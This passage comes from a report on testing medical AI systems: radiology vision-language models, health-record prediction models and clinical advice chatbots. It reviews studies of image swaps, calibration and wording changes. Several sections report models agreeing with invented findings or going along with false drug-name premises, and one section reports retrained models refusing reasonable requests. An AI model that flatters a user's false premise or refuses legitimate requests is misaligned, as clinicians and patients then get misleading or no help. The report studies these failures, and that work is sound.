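Accompanying text can further weaken the scan's influence. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that replacing the image lowered MedGemma's accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.72, while changing the text lowered it much more. In *ModaLens* (2026), MedGemma-27B answered questions about 3,199 chest X-ray cases with and without the written report, and swapping the image changed fewer answers when the report was present. A product that gives the model an earlier report along with a new scan could therefore repeat the earlier report's findings. Testers should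 run the image swap with exactly the text the product will supply.

### Poor images, in graded steps

Corruption tests distort good images by known amounts. ROOD-MRI, a 2023 benchmark, applied the idea to older models that outline brain structures in MRI scans. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) extended it to models that classify images by matching them with text. Its benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions, including noise, blur and contrast changes, at five levels of severity to five types of medical image, for a total of 175 test sets.

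The benchmark's score for one corruption compares the model's error rates with those of a baseline, the general-purpose model CLIP:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅)

Here *E* is the model's error rate at each severity and *B* is the baseline's. If a model's error rates are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the baseline's are 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, the corruption error is 165 ÷ 250, or 0.66. Lower is better, so this score makes the model look robust even though its error rate more than doubled between the mildest and the most severe corruption, while the baseline's rose by only half. Testers should therefore report accuracy on clean images and at every severity alongside the ratio.

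The distortions also have to resemble real faults. Zoom blur imitates a camera lens that moves during a photograph, which has no close equivalent in an MRI scanner. Patient movement during an MRI scan usually produces faint repeated copies of the anatomy. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) uses faults specific to MRI, including motion, banding and aliasing, which makes anatomy from outside the field of view appear in the wrong place.

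Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, added motion, noise, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation to brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and retinal scans. For each type of image they used 100 normal and 100 diseased examples, so guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 60% on unaltered X-rays and roughly 54% on X-rays with mild artefacts. BiomedCLIP, one of the best models on clean X-rays, fell from 76% to 47% with mild noise.

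Some artefacts raised accuracy. For example, mild cropping improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detection of brain tumours by 13%, to 74%. This is still a sign of poor robustness, because a harmless crop shouldn't change the diagnosis. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be more robust, but a hospital would need to repeat the test to know.

Testing on naturally poor images avoids the question of whether artificial defects are realistic. In *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to sort chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from one American hospital, into standard, mildly poor and severely poor. They report that performance declines as image quality falls. For R2GenGPT, a report-drafting model, the BLEU-4 score, which measures how many short runs of words match the radiologist's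 report, fell from 0.123 on standard images to 0.095 on severely poor ones. But its F1 score for 14 standard findings, which penalises both missed and invented findings, was 0.275 on both sets.

Poor image quality may still have reduced the model's performance. An F1 of 0.275 is already low, which left little room for a decline. Lung opacities also appeared in 39% of the severely poor images and 34% of the mildly poor ones, partly because very ill patients often need bedside X-rays in difficult conditions. Models usually score better on more common findings, so this difference could hide a decline caused by image quality.

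Retaken X-rays make it easier to isolate the effect of image quality. When a radiographer sees that an X-ray is blurred, they take another within minutes, so the patient's illness has hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues found 100 such pairs and used them to check their automated image grader. It rated the first image equal to or worse than the second in 99% of pairs, but a grader that gave every image the same rating would have scored 100%. The pairs would be more useful for testing the report-drafting model, by having it draft a report from each image and counting the findings that appear in only one of the two reports.

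### Left, right and the wording of the request

In *Worse than Random*, Yan, He and colleagues (2024) built a test, ProbMed, to catch models that agree with whatever a question suggests. It has 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 images. Each question about something real in the image has a matching question about something invented, such as a disease the patient doesn't have or the wrong location for one they do have. A model that always says yes gets half of the questions right but never both in a pair.

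GPT-4o answered 76% of individual questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 56% of pairs. It did much worse on the location of abnormalities, scoring 24% on the strictest measure, which requires every location question about an image to be right. Random answers would be expected to score 36%. Most of Gemini Pro's location errors came from accepting an invented location, which explains how a model can do worse than chance.

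The models that Yan and colleagues tested are now old, but the tendency to agree persists. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example of a model that was asked about "airspace consolidation on the left side" and reported it on a blank image. A drafting tool needs the same kind of paired test for every finding that has a side. Flipping the scan is convenient, but it also moves the heart to the right of the chest, so a careful model might reasonably report a rare anatomical condition or a mislabelled image.

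The wording of requests also varies, which can reduce accuracy. In one experiment in *Perceive and Calibrate*, deleting, adding, swapping or replacing characters in the question each lowered the model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and adding unrelated sentences lowered it by 6. Changing the form of the answer can have a larger effect. Cheng and colleagues found that, on chest X-rays with mild motion artefacts, GPT-4o detected 81% of diseased cases when it had to fill in a fixed structure, but 33% when they asked it to reason step by step. Testers of a drafting tool should rephrase requests as radiologists would and count the findings that change, since changes in the draft's wording alone may be harmless.

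### New hospitals and new house styles

A pathology laboratory can test a new scanner by putting the same glass slide through several machines, but a hospital can't do this with X-rays because the repeated exposures would give patients radiation for no medical benefit. Testers have to withhold all of one maker's scans from training, compare results between makers, and check that the patients are similar. If one maker supplies the portable machines and another the fixed ones, a difference in results may come from how ill the patients are. MRI uses no ionizing radiation, so the same volunteers can be scanned in several machines.

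There is little evidence from new hospitals. Mehmood and colleagues write that robustness to such changes is poorly tested and that many influential evaluations depend on chest X-rays from a single institution. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, report that classification is often significantly worse on outside data. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their swaps on CheXpert, a different collection, every system behaved the same way, so the failure to use the image was evidently not specific to one hospital's data.

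A large difference between hospitals in the number of errors per drafted report can be hard to interpret. *RadMatch* (2026) compares each draft with the radiologist's report finding by finding. By this method, the best models left 0.37 significant errors per report on the IU-Xray collection and over five times as many, 2.08, on MIMIC-CXR. But the IU-Xray reports contain an average of only 0.65 significant findings, compared with 2.9 for MIMIC-CXR. The models therefore made 0.57 and 0.72 errors per significant finding, so most of the gap arises because the MIMIC-CXR patients had more findings to report.

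Differences in reporting style between hospitals also cause false alarms. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) shows that the same draft can get different scores against two reference reports with identical clinical findings, because the references differ in structure, detail or terminology. A tool can therefore appear to get worse when it moves to a hospital where radiologists write shorter reports, even if it misses no more findings than before.

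Scores based on word overlap can favor a draft that gets a finding wrong, which is more dangerous than penalizing a correct draft for its wording. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A draft that says "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." matches five of the six words but puts the fluid on the wrong side. It would score higher than "Fluid at the left lung base, lungs fully expanded," which is much closer to the truth but shares almost no words with the original. Yet only four of the 13 representative studies that Mehmood and colleagues audited included evaluation by human experts.

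A whole report is harder to score than a single finding, which is either right or wrong, and it has more chances for error. If a model is right about each of 14 findings 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 49% of its reports will be right about all 14. An average across findings also gives a missed collapsed lung the same weight as a missed old rib fracture. Testers should report each serious finding separately and then check its details, such as size. Scans are often done to see whether a tumour has grown, but *RadMatch* found that one CT model, NV-Reason-CT, gave a size for only 13 of the 1,852 findings that it matched and the radiologist had given a size for.

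### When declining is the right output

Some images are too distorted to support a correct report, and a model should flag them instead of drafting one. Cheng and colleagues gave models images so distorted that nobody could reliably classify them, and on average the models flagged only 19% of the brain MRI scans and 12% of the X-rays. The set also included strongly rotated images, which is debatable because a radiologist could often rotate them back.

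Whether a scan is good enough to use depends on the task. *Toward Vision Language Model-based Assessment of Clinical Quality and Usability* (2026) gives a rule for heart MRI scans that doctors use to plan ablation, a treatment for abnormal heart rhythm. A scan is usable only if it isn't rated poor for motion, the outline of the left atrium or the region of the pulmonary veins. Noise alone doesn't rule it out. A specification for an MRI assistant would need a separate rule for each use.

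The sickest patients often have the worst images, so a tool that declines every imperfect scan will leave the people who most need a quick report without one. It is often better to decline only the parts of the report that the image can't support. For example, the tool can draft the finding that a breathing tube is in the right place and mark the lung bases as not visible.

Models detect some bad inputs more reliably than others. When Lotfinia and colleagues asked Gemma-4-26B whether a finding was present, it declined every question that came without an image, 86% of those with a photograph of a cat, and only 45% of those with random noise. An X-ray of the wrong patient is harder to detect because nothing in it looks out of place. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that even a model trained to refuse often answers when the wrong image comes from the same field. The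 hospital's software should therefore match the scan to the patient before the model receives anything.

Studies also count refusals differently. Gu and colleagues scored them as errors, which is why GPT-4o, the most cautious model without the image, came last with 3%. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the questions that a system answered, which flatters a model that avoids hard cases. An invented example with 900 readable scans and 100 unreadable ones shows how much this matters:

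| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: correct draft | 810 | 760 |
| Readable: wrong draft | 90 | 50 |
| Readable: declined | 0 | 90 |
| Unreadable: drafted anyway | 100 | 20 |
| Unreadable: declined | 0 | 80 |

On readable scans, tool A scores 90%. Tool B scores 84% if refusals count as errors and 94% if they are left out, so the ranking depends on how refusals are scored. The full counts are more informative. Tool A sends the radiologist 190 drafts that are wrong or have no basis, while tool B sends 70. However, tool B also declines 90 readable scans, which someone has to report from scratch. Testers should publish refusal rates for both readable and unreadable scans, and compare tools at the same refusal rate on readable scans.

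A product's required output format can also suppress refusals. Cheng and colleagues tested one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on severely distorted brain MRI scans. It flagged poor quality in 63% of cases when it could answer freely, but in 5% when it had to follow a fixed structure. A report template therefore needs a field for "image not adequate", and the refusal test has to use that template.

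## Models that predict illness from patient records

Some medical foundation models predict a patient's future illnesses from the diagnoses, drugs and test results in the health record. Hospitals could use these forecasts to decide whom to screen or how many beds to plan for. A record contains only what staff looked for and wrote down, so a model's input can change when coding rules or testing habits change, even if patients' health does not.

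### From codes to a forecast

A record model processes a patient's history much as a language model processes text. Software converts each diagnosis, prescription or test result into one or more tokens, the model's units of input, and puts them in chronological order. The model then learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a small model of this kind, Delphi-2M, on 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research study. Its input is a list of diagnoses with the patient's age at each, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. From this list it calculates a daily rate, λ, for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. If the rate stays constant, the chance of the disease within a year is:

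P = 1 − exp(−365.25 × λ)

A rate of 0.0003 a day gives a risk of about 10% over a year. The model can also simulate a patient's future by repeatedly picking the next disease and waiting time at random according to these rates and adding them to the history.

The Comet models from Epic, an American supplier of health record software, make all their predictions by simulating patients' futures. If a stroke occurs in 6 of a patient's 60 simulated futures, the stated risk is 10%. Stanford's CLMBR models instead turn the patient's history into an embedding, and a simple classifier trained on such embeddings predicts one outcome, such as death in hospital.

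### How time and place affect a record

In October 2015, American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the standard disease codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* found that predictive performance had declined slightly over the years, then fell markedly after the switch. A model trained on the old codes could no longer identify the same diseases under the new ones.

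Laboratory panels cause similar problems. Comet has tokens for only the 1,000 most common numeric tests, so a new test outside that list does not appear in its input. Hospitals also measure different things. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney disease predictions on records from a Boston hospital. The researchers had to estimate seven missing inputs, and the predictions scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

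New treatments can make a disease rarer without changing its warning signs. The disease is also rarer, with the same warning signs, when a model is moved to a healthier district. Xian and colleagues list resistance to such changes as prevalence-shift robustness, separately from longitudinal robustness, which covers change over time in general.

Records also reflect who gets tested. Suppose doctors order a blood test for heart damage only when they suspect a heart attack. The order then predicts a heart attack whatever the result. If the hospital later adds the test to its routine admission panel, the order appears in almost every patient's record and predicts very little.

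Delphi-2M was trained on UK Biobank, which combines hospital, general practice and other records, but some participants lack one or more of these sources. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people who have any other hospital record as for people who have none. Part of that difference is probably real, because people who go to hospital are sicker. But Shmatko and colleagues think some of these associations come from gaps in the data. If so, the model will underestimate the risk for a patient whose hospital records are missing.

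### Ranking can hold while calibration fails

Most studies of record models report the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who falls ill than to one who stays well. It measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, not calibration (whether, for example, 10% of patients given a 10% risk fall ill).

In the invented example below, a model gives each patient a risk of 2%, 10% or 30%. It is perfectly calibrated at the old hospital, but the illness is about half as common at the new one.

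| Stated risk | Old hospital: patients | Fell ill | New hospital: patients | Fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 (2%) | 495 | 5 (1.0%) |
| 10% | 300 | 30 (10%) | 285 | 15 (5.3%) |
| 30% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 170 | 30 (17.6%) |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 100 | 950 | 50 |

The AUC is 0.79 at both hospitals because sick patients are spread across the three risk levels in the same proportions at each hospital, and so are healthy patients. But the predicted risks at the new hospital add up to 89 cases, and only 50 occur. If doctors there offer a preventive drug to everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, they will treat 285 people whose real risk is about 5%.

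The hospital can easily correct this error by halving the odds behind each stated risk, because the odds of illness have halved. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 18, or 5.3%. Similarly, 30% becomes 17.6% and 2% becomes 1.0%. This correction would not work if the new hospital coded one disease differently, because the model would then rank some patients in the wrong order.

*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports on a model, not a foundation model, that was trained on people who joined an American research programme in 2004–2005 and tested on people who joined in 2010–2021. The share who developed Alzheimer's disease differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two groups. The model still ranked people well by risk, but its calibration slope was 2.06. The ideal slope is 1, and a higher one means the model understates high risks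 and overstates low ones.

Platt scaling, which adjusts the odds with two numbers, brought the calibration slope close enough to 1 that the remaining difference could be due to chance. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, overcorrected to a slope of 0.14, apparently because it was fitted to only 205 patients.

How much local data a hospital needs is uncertain. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used simulated patients, whose true risks are known. No model was reliably well calibrated, even when developed on 3,000 patients. After recalibration on 500 local patients, the foundation models matched a classical regression that had been recalibrated the same way. These models take one row of values per patient, so the figure of 500 may not apply to models that take a sequence of events. It would also be too small for rare diseases,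 because if 1% of patients fall ill, 500 records contain about five cases.

### Training on early years, testing on later ones

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained CLMBR and its classifiers on Stanford records from 2009–2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021. For comparison, they trained a simple regression on counts of the codes in each record. They also trained regressions on data from each later year, which helps show whether an old model has become outdated or later patients' outcomes are harder to predict.

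For hospital stays of a week or more, CLMBR's AUC fell by an average of 1.3% in later years, compared with 4.5% for the simple regression. For admission to intensive care, AUC had fallen by 3.3% for CLMBR and 8.0% for the regression by 2017–2021. But for readmission within 30 days, CLMBR's AUC fell more than the regression's, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%. Calibration results were mixed, with CLMBR sometimes worse. The study supports using foundation models to slow the decline in how well predictions rank patients by risk, but only at one hospital and for some outcomes, and a hospital would still need to recheck the predicted risks periodically.

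Models trained on more patients were also more robust. But the larger training sets included more recent years, so size may not fully explain the difference.

The Epic sepsis model, an older product that was not a foundation model, was developed on data from 2013–2015 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on Michigan Medicine patients from 2018–2019 and published the results in 2021. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the model performed worse than expected and produced many false alerts. They present this as an example of change over time, but the test patients also came from a different place than the development data.

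### Moving to another hospital

*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger CLMBR model, trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients, on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and a general hospital in Boston. The study averaged the model's AUC over eight outcomes, including death, long stays and abnormal blood results.

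| | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of patients | 7 | 56 |
| Died in hospital | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| AUC, conventional model trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| AUC, Stanford model unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| AUC, Stanford model with further local training | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The unchanged model's lead over the conventional one could be due to chance, but its lead after further training was statistically significant. The model did this even though its vocabulary lacked many local codes. It processed 51% fewer coded events in Toronto, and 31% fewer in Boston, than foundation models trained on those hospitals' own records. The conventional model was still better at predicting long hospital stays in both cities.

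Only the part of the system that produces the embeddings was unchanged. The researchers trained the final classifiers on local patients, so the classifiers had already learned how common each outcome was there. The study is therefore good evidence that embeddings can move between hospitals, but it provides little evidence about a product whose classifiers are trained before it arrives.

Local training may also explain much of the good calibration. The Stanford model's expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual risk, was 0.005 in Toronto and 0.007 in Boston. In the invented example above, the error at the new hospital is about 0.04. But when outcomes are rare, this error can be small even if the predictions are poor. Only 0.24% of the Toronto patients had a dangerously low sodium level. A model that gave every child a risk of 0.6%, more than double the true figure,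 would have an error of 0.004. Testers should therefore also compare the number of predicted cases with the number that occurred.

Long records need a separate check because their older parts may have little influence on the prediction, and the patients with the longest histories are often the sickest. The released Stanford model has a context window of 496 codes, according to *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, while the records it learned from averaged an estimated 706 events.

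More recent evidence is limited and less encouraging. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports, citing earlier studies, that record models routinely lose substantial performance when they move between institutions. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) tested a model of blood test results on two outside datasets without adjusting it. For kidney disease, its AUC was 0.69 on one and 0.67 on the other. An AUC of 0.67 means that, when comparing a patient who develops the disease with one who does not, the model gives the wrong patient the higher risk about a third of the time. The paper nonetheless concludes that the patterns generalise across health systems. One dataset also had no codes for cancer spread, so the researchers could not test that prediction there.

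### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M on the records of 1.93 million Danes without retraining or adjusting it. They gave the model each person's history up to the start of 2016, skipped a year, and checked its predictions against diagnoses made in 2017. The gap reduces how much of a model's measured accuracy comes from predicting illnesses that doctors are already investigating.

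The average AUC was 0.67 on the Danish data, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. Diseases that were easier to predict in Britain were mostly easier to predict in Denmark too (correlation 0.76). This is a good result, especially since the Danish data had no information on smoking, drinking or weight. About four in five people in the British test had also contributed their earlier records to the model's training, which favoured the British result.

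The researchers made the Danish data resemble the British data by translating older diagnoses into the newer codes and removing codes that UK Biobank did not contain. They tested only diseases with at least 25 cases. A hospital that connected the model to its own records would have to prepare its data in the same way, and mistakes in that preparation could reduce accuracy more than moving the model to a new setting does.

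The paper also reports an AUC of 0.76 for British patients, but this is for predicting the next diagnosis whenever it comes, often within weeks of a related illness. Changing the prediction task lowered the British AUC by 0.07, while testing on Danish patients lowered it by only 0.02. Models that predict illness from records are therefore hard to compare unless their tests use the same gap and forecast period.

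It is much less clear whether the predicted risks carried over to Denmark. In Britain, predicted rates closely matched the observed numbers of cases within five-year age bands, but for Denmark the paper's text discusses only ranking. There are good reasons to expect errors. UK Biobank's volunteers are wealthier and better educated than the British population. The study also recruited only living people, mostly aged 40 to 70, so its data contain no deaths before recruitment, and Delphi-2M's estimates reflect that gap. A screening programme that invites everyone above a fixed risk would need to check calibration on its own population first.

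### Epic's Comet models

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained Comet on the records of 118 million patients from Cosmos, a database to which 310 health systems contribute. Without task-specific training, the largest Comet model matched or beat specialised models on most of 78 tasks. For readmission within 30 days, its AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model. It also made well-calibrated predictions of how many times a patient would visit a clinic or hospital in the next year.

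These results provide little evidence about robustness to changes in time or place. Waxler and colleagues, most of whom work at Epic, set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing, so the same hospitals and years appear in both the training and test data. They leave tests across time, and calibration within particular groups of patients, to future work.

Estimating risk by simulation creates another calibration problem. For first diagnoses of several diseases, Comet generated 60 futures per patient, so its lowest possible nonzero risk estimate was 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Each of these diseases developed in fewer than 1.5% of patients. If a patient's true risk is 1% and the simulations are accurate, the disease has a 55% chance of appearing in none of the 60 futures, which makes the estimated risk zero. With 300 futures, that chance falls to about 5%, but the simulations require five times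 as much computation.

Comet also flagged many patients weeks before their diagnosis of a liver, pancreatic or rheumatic disease. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model detected the illness early or was responding to tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected it. To check, a tester could remove recent test orders from the input and count how many of the early warnings remain.

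Cosmos is large enough for much stronger tests. Epic could train a model on records up to 2022 and test it on records from 2024, leaving some health systems out of training. Because Cosmos merges each patient's records across systems, training would also have to exclude every patient seen at those systems. Every contributor uses Epic's software, so hospitals that use another supplier's software would still need a separate test.

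## Language models that advise clinicians

Doctors and nurses can describe a patient to a language model and ask for a likely diagnosis or the next step. Unlike a record model, which receives standard codes, this kind of model receives whatever the clinician types, which may be hurried, misspelt, incomplete or wrong. Testers vary the description of one case and check that the advice changes only when it should.

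In an invented case, a 64-year-old woman becomes suddenly breathless ten days after bowel surgery. She has sharp pain when she breathes in, a pulse of 112 and a swollen left calf, but her blood pressure is normal. A junior doctor asks which test she needs next. Her signs strongly suggest a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), so the right answer is a CT scan of the lung arteries with injected dye.

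| Change | Example | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Can't catch her breath" replaces "breathless" | No |
| Typing error | "Swolen calf" | No, unless the error alters a fact. If the pulse becomes 12, the model should query it |
| Reordered facts | The surgery comes last | No, if the sequence of events stays clear |
| Irrelevant detail | She has two cats | No |
| Wrong detail in the record | The record lists an allergy to the dye that she does not have | Yes, because the model cannot know that the entry is wrong |
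| Colleague's mistaken opinion | "The surgeon is sure it's a pulled muscle" | No, and the model should explain why it disagrees |
| Missing data | Nobody has recorded her kidney function | Partly. The model should point out the gap, because the dye can harm weak kidneys |

A tester who counted every change of advice as a failure would penalise a model for taking the allergy into account.

### Wording and typing errors

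In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect the advice. The messages were posts from a Reddit health forum and questions paired with summaries of cancer patients, and the researchers left out conditions tied to one sex. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model adapted for medicine, answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or get a test or other resource.

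The figures below are averages over the four models, in percentage points above the rate the researchers found when they repeated the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice on home care changed | Advice wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
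| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Tone seems to have mattered more than spelling, although the margins of error overlap. Overall accuracy did not change, so a tester who measured only accuracy would have missed the extra patients the models wrongly told to stay home.

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed cases from medical exams and skin clinics. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 7.0 percentage points and extra spaces by 8.7, even though the spaces carry no information.

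The changes of tone are less clearly neutral, because "my calf is sort of swollen, maybe" is weaker evidence of a clot than "my calf is swollen", and a careful doctor might respond to it differently. Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages for tone and gender and also sorted the answers, so its mistakes could have affected the results. The researchers checked samples of its rewrites and its sorting by hand. They had reliable answers from clinicians for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit cases.

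### Comparing models with people

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, added a human comparison. They turned 200 cases into 800 versions, including the originals. GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and Palmyra-Med answered the same three yes-or-no questions about home care, clinic visits and resources. Three medical students from a group of 36 also answered these questions for each version. The students recommended home care far more often than the models, which almost never did.

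The researchers conclude that changes of gender and style influence models more than people. Their evidence is mutual information, a measure of how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Here *a* is the answer to the original case and *b* the answer to the altered one, and the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. The researchers treat a higher value as a sign of steadier decisions, but the value also depends on how often each answer occurs. A model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.14 bits, while a student who recommends it in half of the cases and changes a fifth of the answers scores 0.28 bits. The models recommended home care in almost no cases and extra resources in almost all of them, so their low scores on these questions may come from giving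 nearly the same answer in every case, not from instability. The counts of changed answers in *The Medium is the Message* are better evidence that wording affects the models.

Gourabathina and colleagues also used GPT-4 to turn 100 cases into conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient, then summarise the patient's replies. With the summaries, students recommended home care over 30% more often and extra resources 20% less often, while the models' average advice hardly changed. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some individual changes reflect differences between students, but those differences should largely average out.

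The researchers acknowledge that the summaries may have hidden or played down clinical details. If so, the students may have been right to change their advice, and it would be a bad sign that the models did not change theirs. For example, a clot should seem less likely if the summary of the breathless woman's case omits her swollen calf.

Neither study changed only the order of the facts. The conversations came closest, because the AI doctor drew out the facts one question at a time, but details could also be lost in the process. Shuffling the sentences of a case would better isolate the effect of order.

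### The wording of the clinician's request

Clinicians also phrase the same request in different ways. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested three models small enough to run on a single workstation. A hospital might choose such models to keep patient data on its own computers. The models worked through six invented emergencies, including a pulmonary embolism, in three stages each. At every stage they gave probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving oxygen or transferring the patient to intensive care. Harada compared their responses to a neutral request with those to 20 variants, including politer, shorter and more urgent ones.

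The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge:

D = √[½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)]

Here *p* is the set of probabilities after the neutral request, *q* the set after the variant and *m* the average of the two. Suppose the neutral request gives a CT scan 60% and antibiotics 40%, and the variant reverses those figures. The distance is then 0.14 with natural logarithms or 0.17 with base-2 logarithms. These are the results under the standard instructions:

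| Model | Distance, diagnoses | Distance, actions | First-choice action changed, last stage | Invalid outputs, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 47% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 39% | 0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.16 | 0.33 | 58% | 27% |

All three models were less stable on actions than on diagnoses. This may be partly because the patients were very ill by the last stage and needed several of the eight actions at once, which makes the choice of a first action somewhat arbitrary. Harada measured only stability, not whether any of the advice was right.

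Some of the variants might reasonably change the advice. For example, a doctor whose main request is that the model not miss a severe illness should perhaps get a more cautious plan. The percentages also include changes that would have occurred if Harada had repeated the neutral request.

Instructions meant to stabilize the answers reduced Gemma's average distance by 27% but had little effect on the other two models. But by the last stage, Gemma's stated first choice matched the action to which it gave the highest probability only 39% of the time. Two products using the same output would often give different advice if one displayed the stated first choice and the other displayed the most probable action.

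### Wrong details

The false allergy in the breathless woman's record is believable, so no model could detect the error from the text alone. A model with sound medical knowledge could, however, flag a detail that does not exist in medicine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 cases for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, each containing one invented test, sign or condition, and had physicians check them. A model failed a case if it elaborated on the invented detail.

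The highest failure rate was 82%. An instruction designed to reduce such errors lowered the six models' average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in a model's word choice, made no significant difference. The models failed slightly more often on short versions of the cases than on longer ones with the same medical content.

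### A colleague's mistake

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would go along with a false premise that they had the knowledge to reject. They chose 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly, then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs. For example, a user would make this error by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but it refused only 21 of the 50.

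When the researchers told the models they could refuse, refusals rose to 32 out of 50 requests for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o. When they also prompted the models to recall the facts about the drug names, both models refused 47 requests and gave the correct reason. The recall prompt is less useful in practice, because whoever writes it has to know in advance which fact the user will get wrong.

Further training on 300 such requests made the models refuse more often without these hints. For cancer drugs that were not in the training set, refusals rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama3-8B. But the retrained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests, respectively. Chen and colleagues describe this as a successful balance, though clinicians might find that failure rate too high.

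How confidently a colleague states a mistaken opinion also matters. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt included someone else's opinion in assertive language, and advises users to hedge. This advice is hard to follow because a surgeon who is sure that a patient has pulled a muscle will probably say so plainly. Testers should therefore present the same mistaken opinion as a question, a suggestion and a firm statement. They should also include correct opinions, since a model that contradicted every colleague would otherwise get a perfect score.

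### Missing facts and missing answers

Models also differ in which missing information affects them most. According to *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, leaving out the patient's past illnesses and history affected Gemini 1.5 Flash more, while GPT-4o was stable across different kinds of missing information. A doctor would also do worse with less information, so a fall in accuracy is not necessarily the model's fault. Counting how often the model asks for the missing fact or states its assumptions is more useful than measuring the fall in accuracy.

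Users sometimes ask a model to choose from a list of diagnoses that omits the right one. A junior doctor might ask whether a patient has pneumonia, a pulled muscle or a heart attack when the best answer is none of them. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, simulated this situation with multiple-choice exam questions. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them.

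| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

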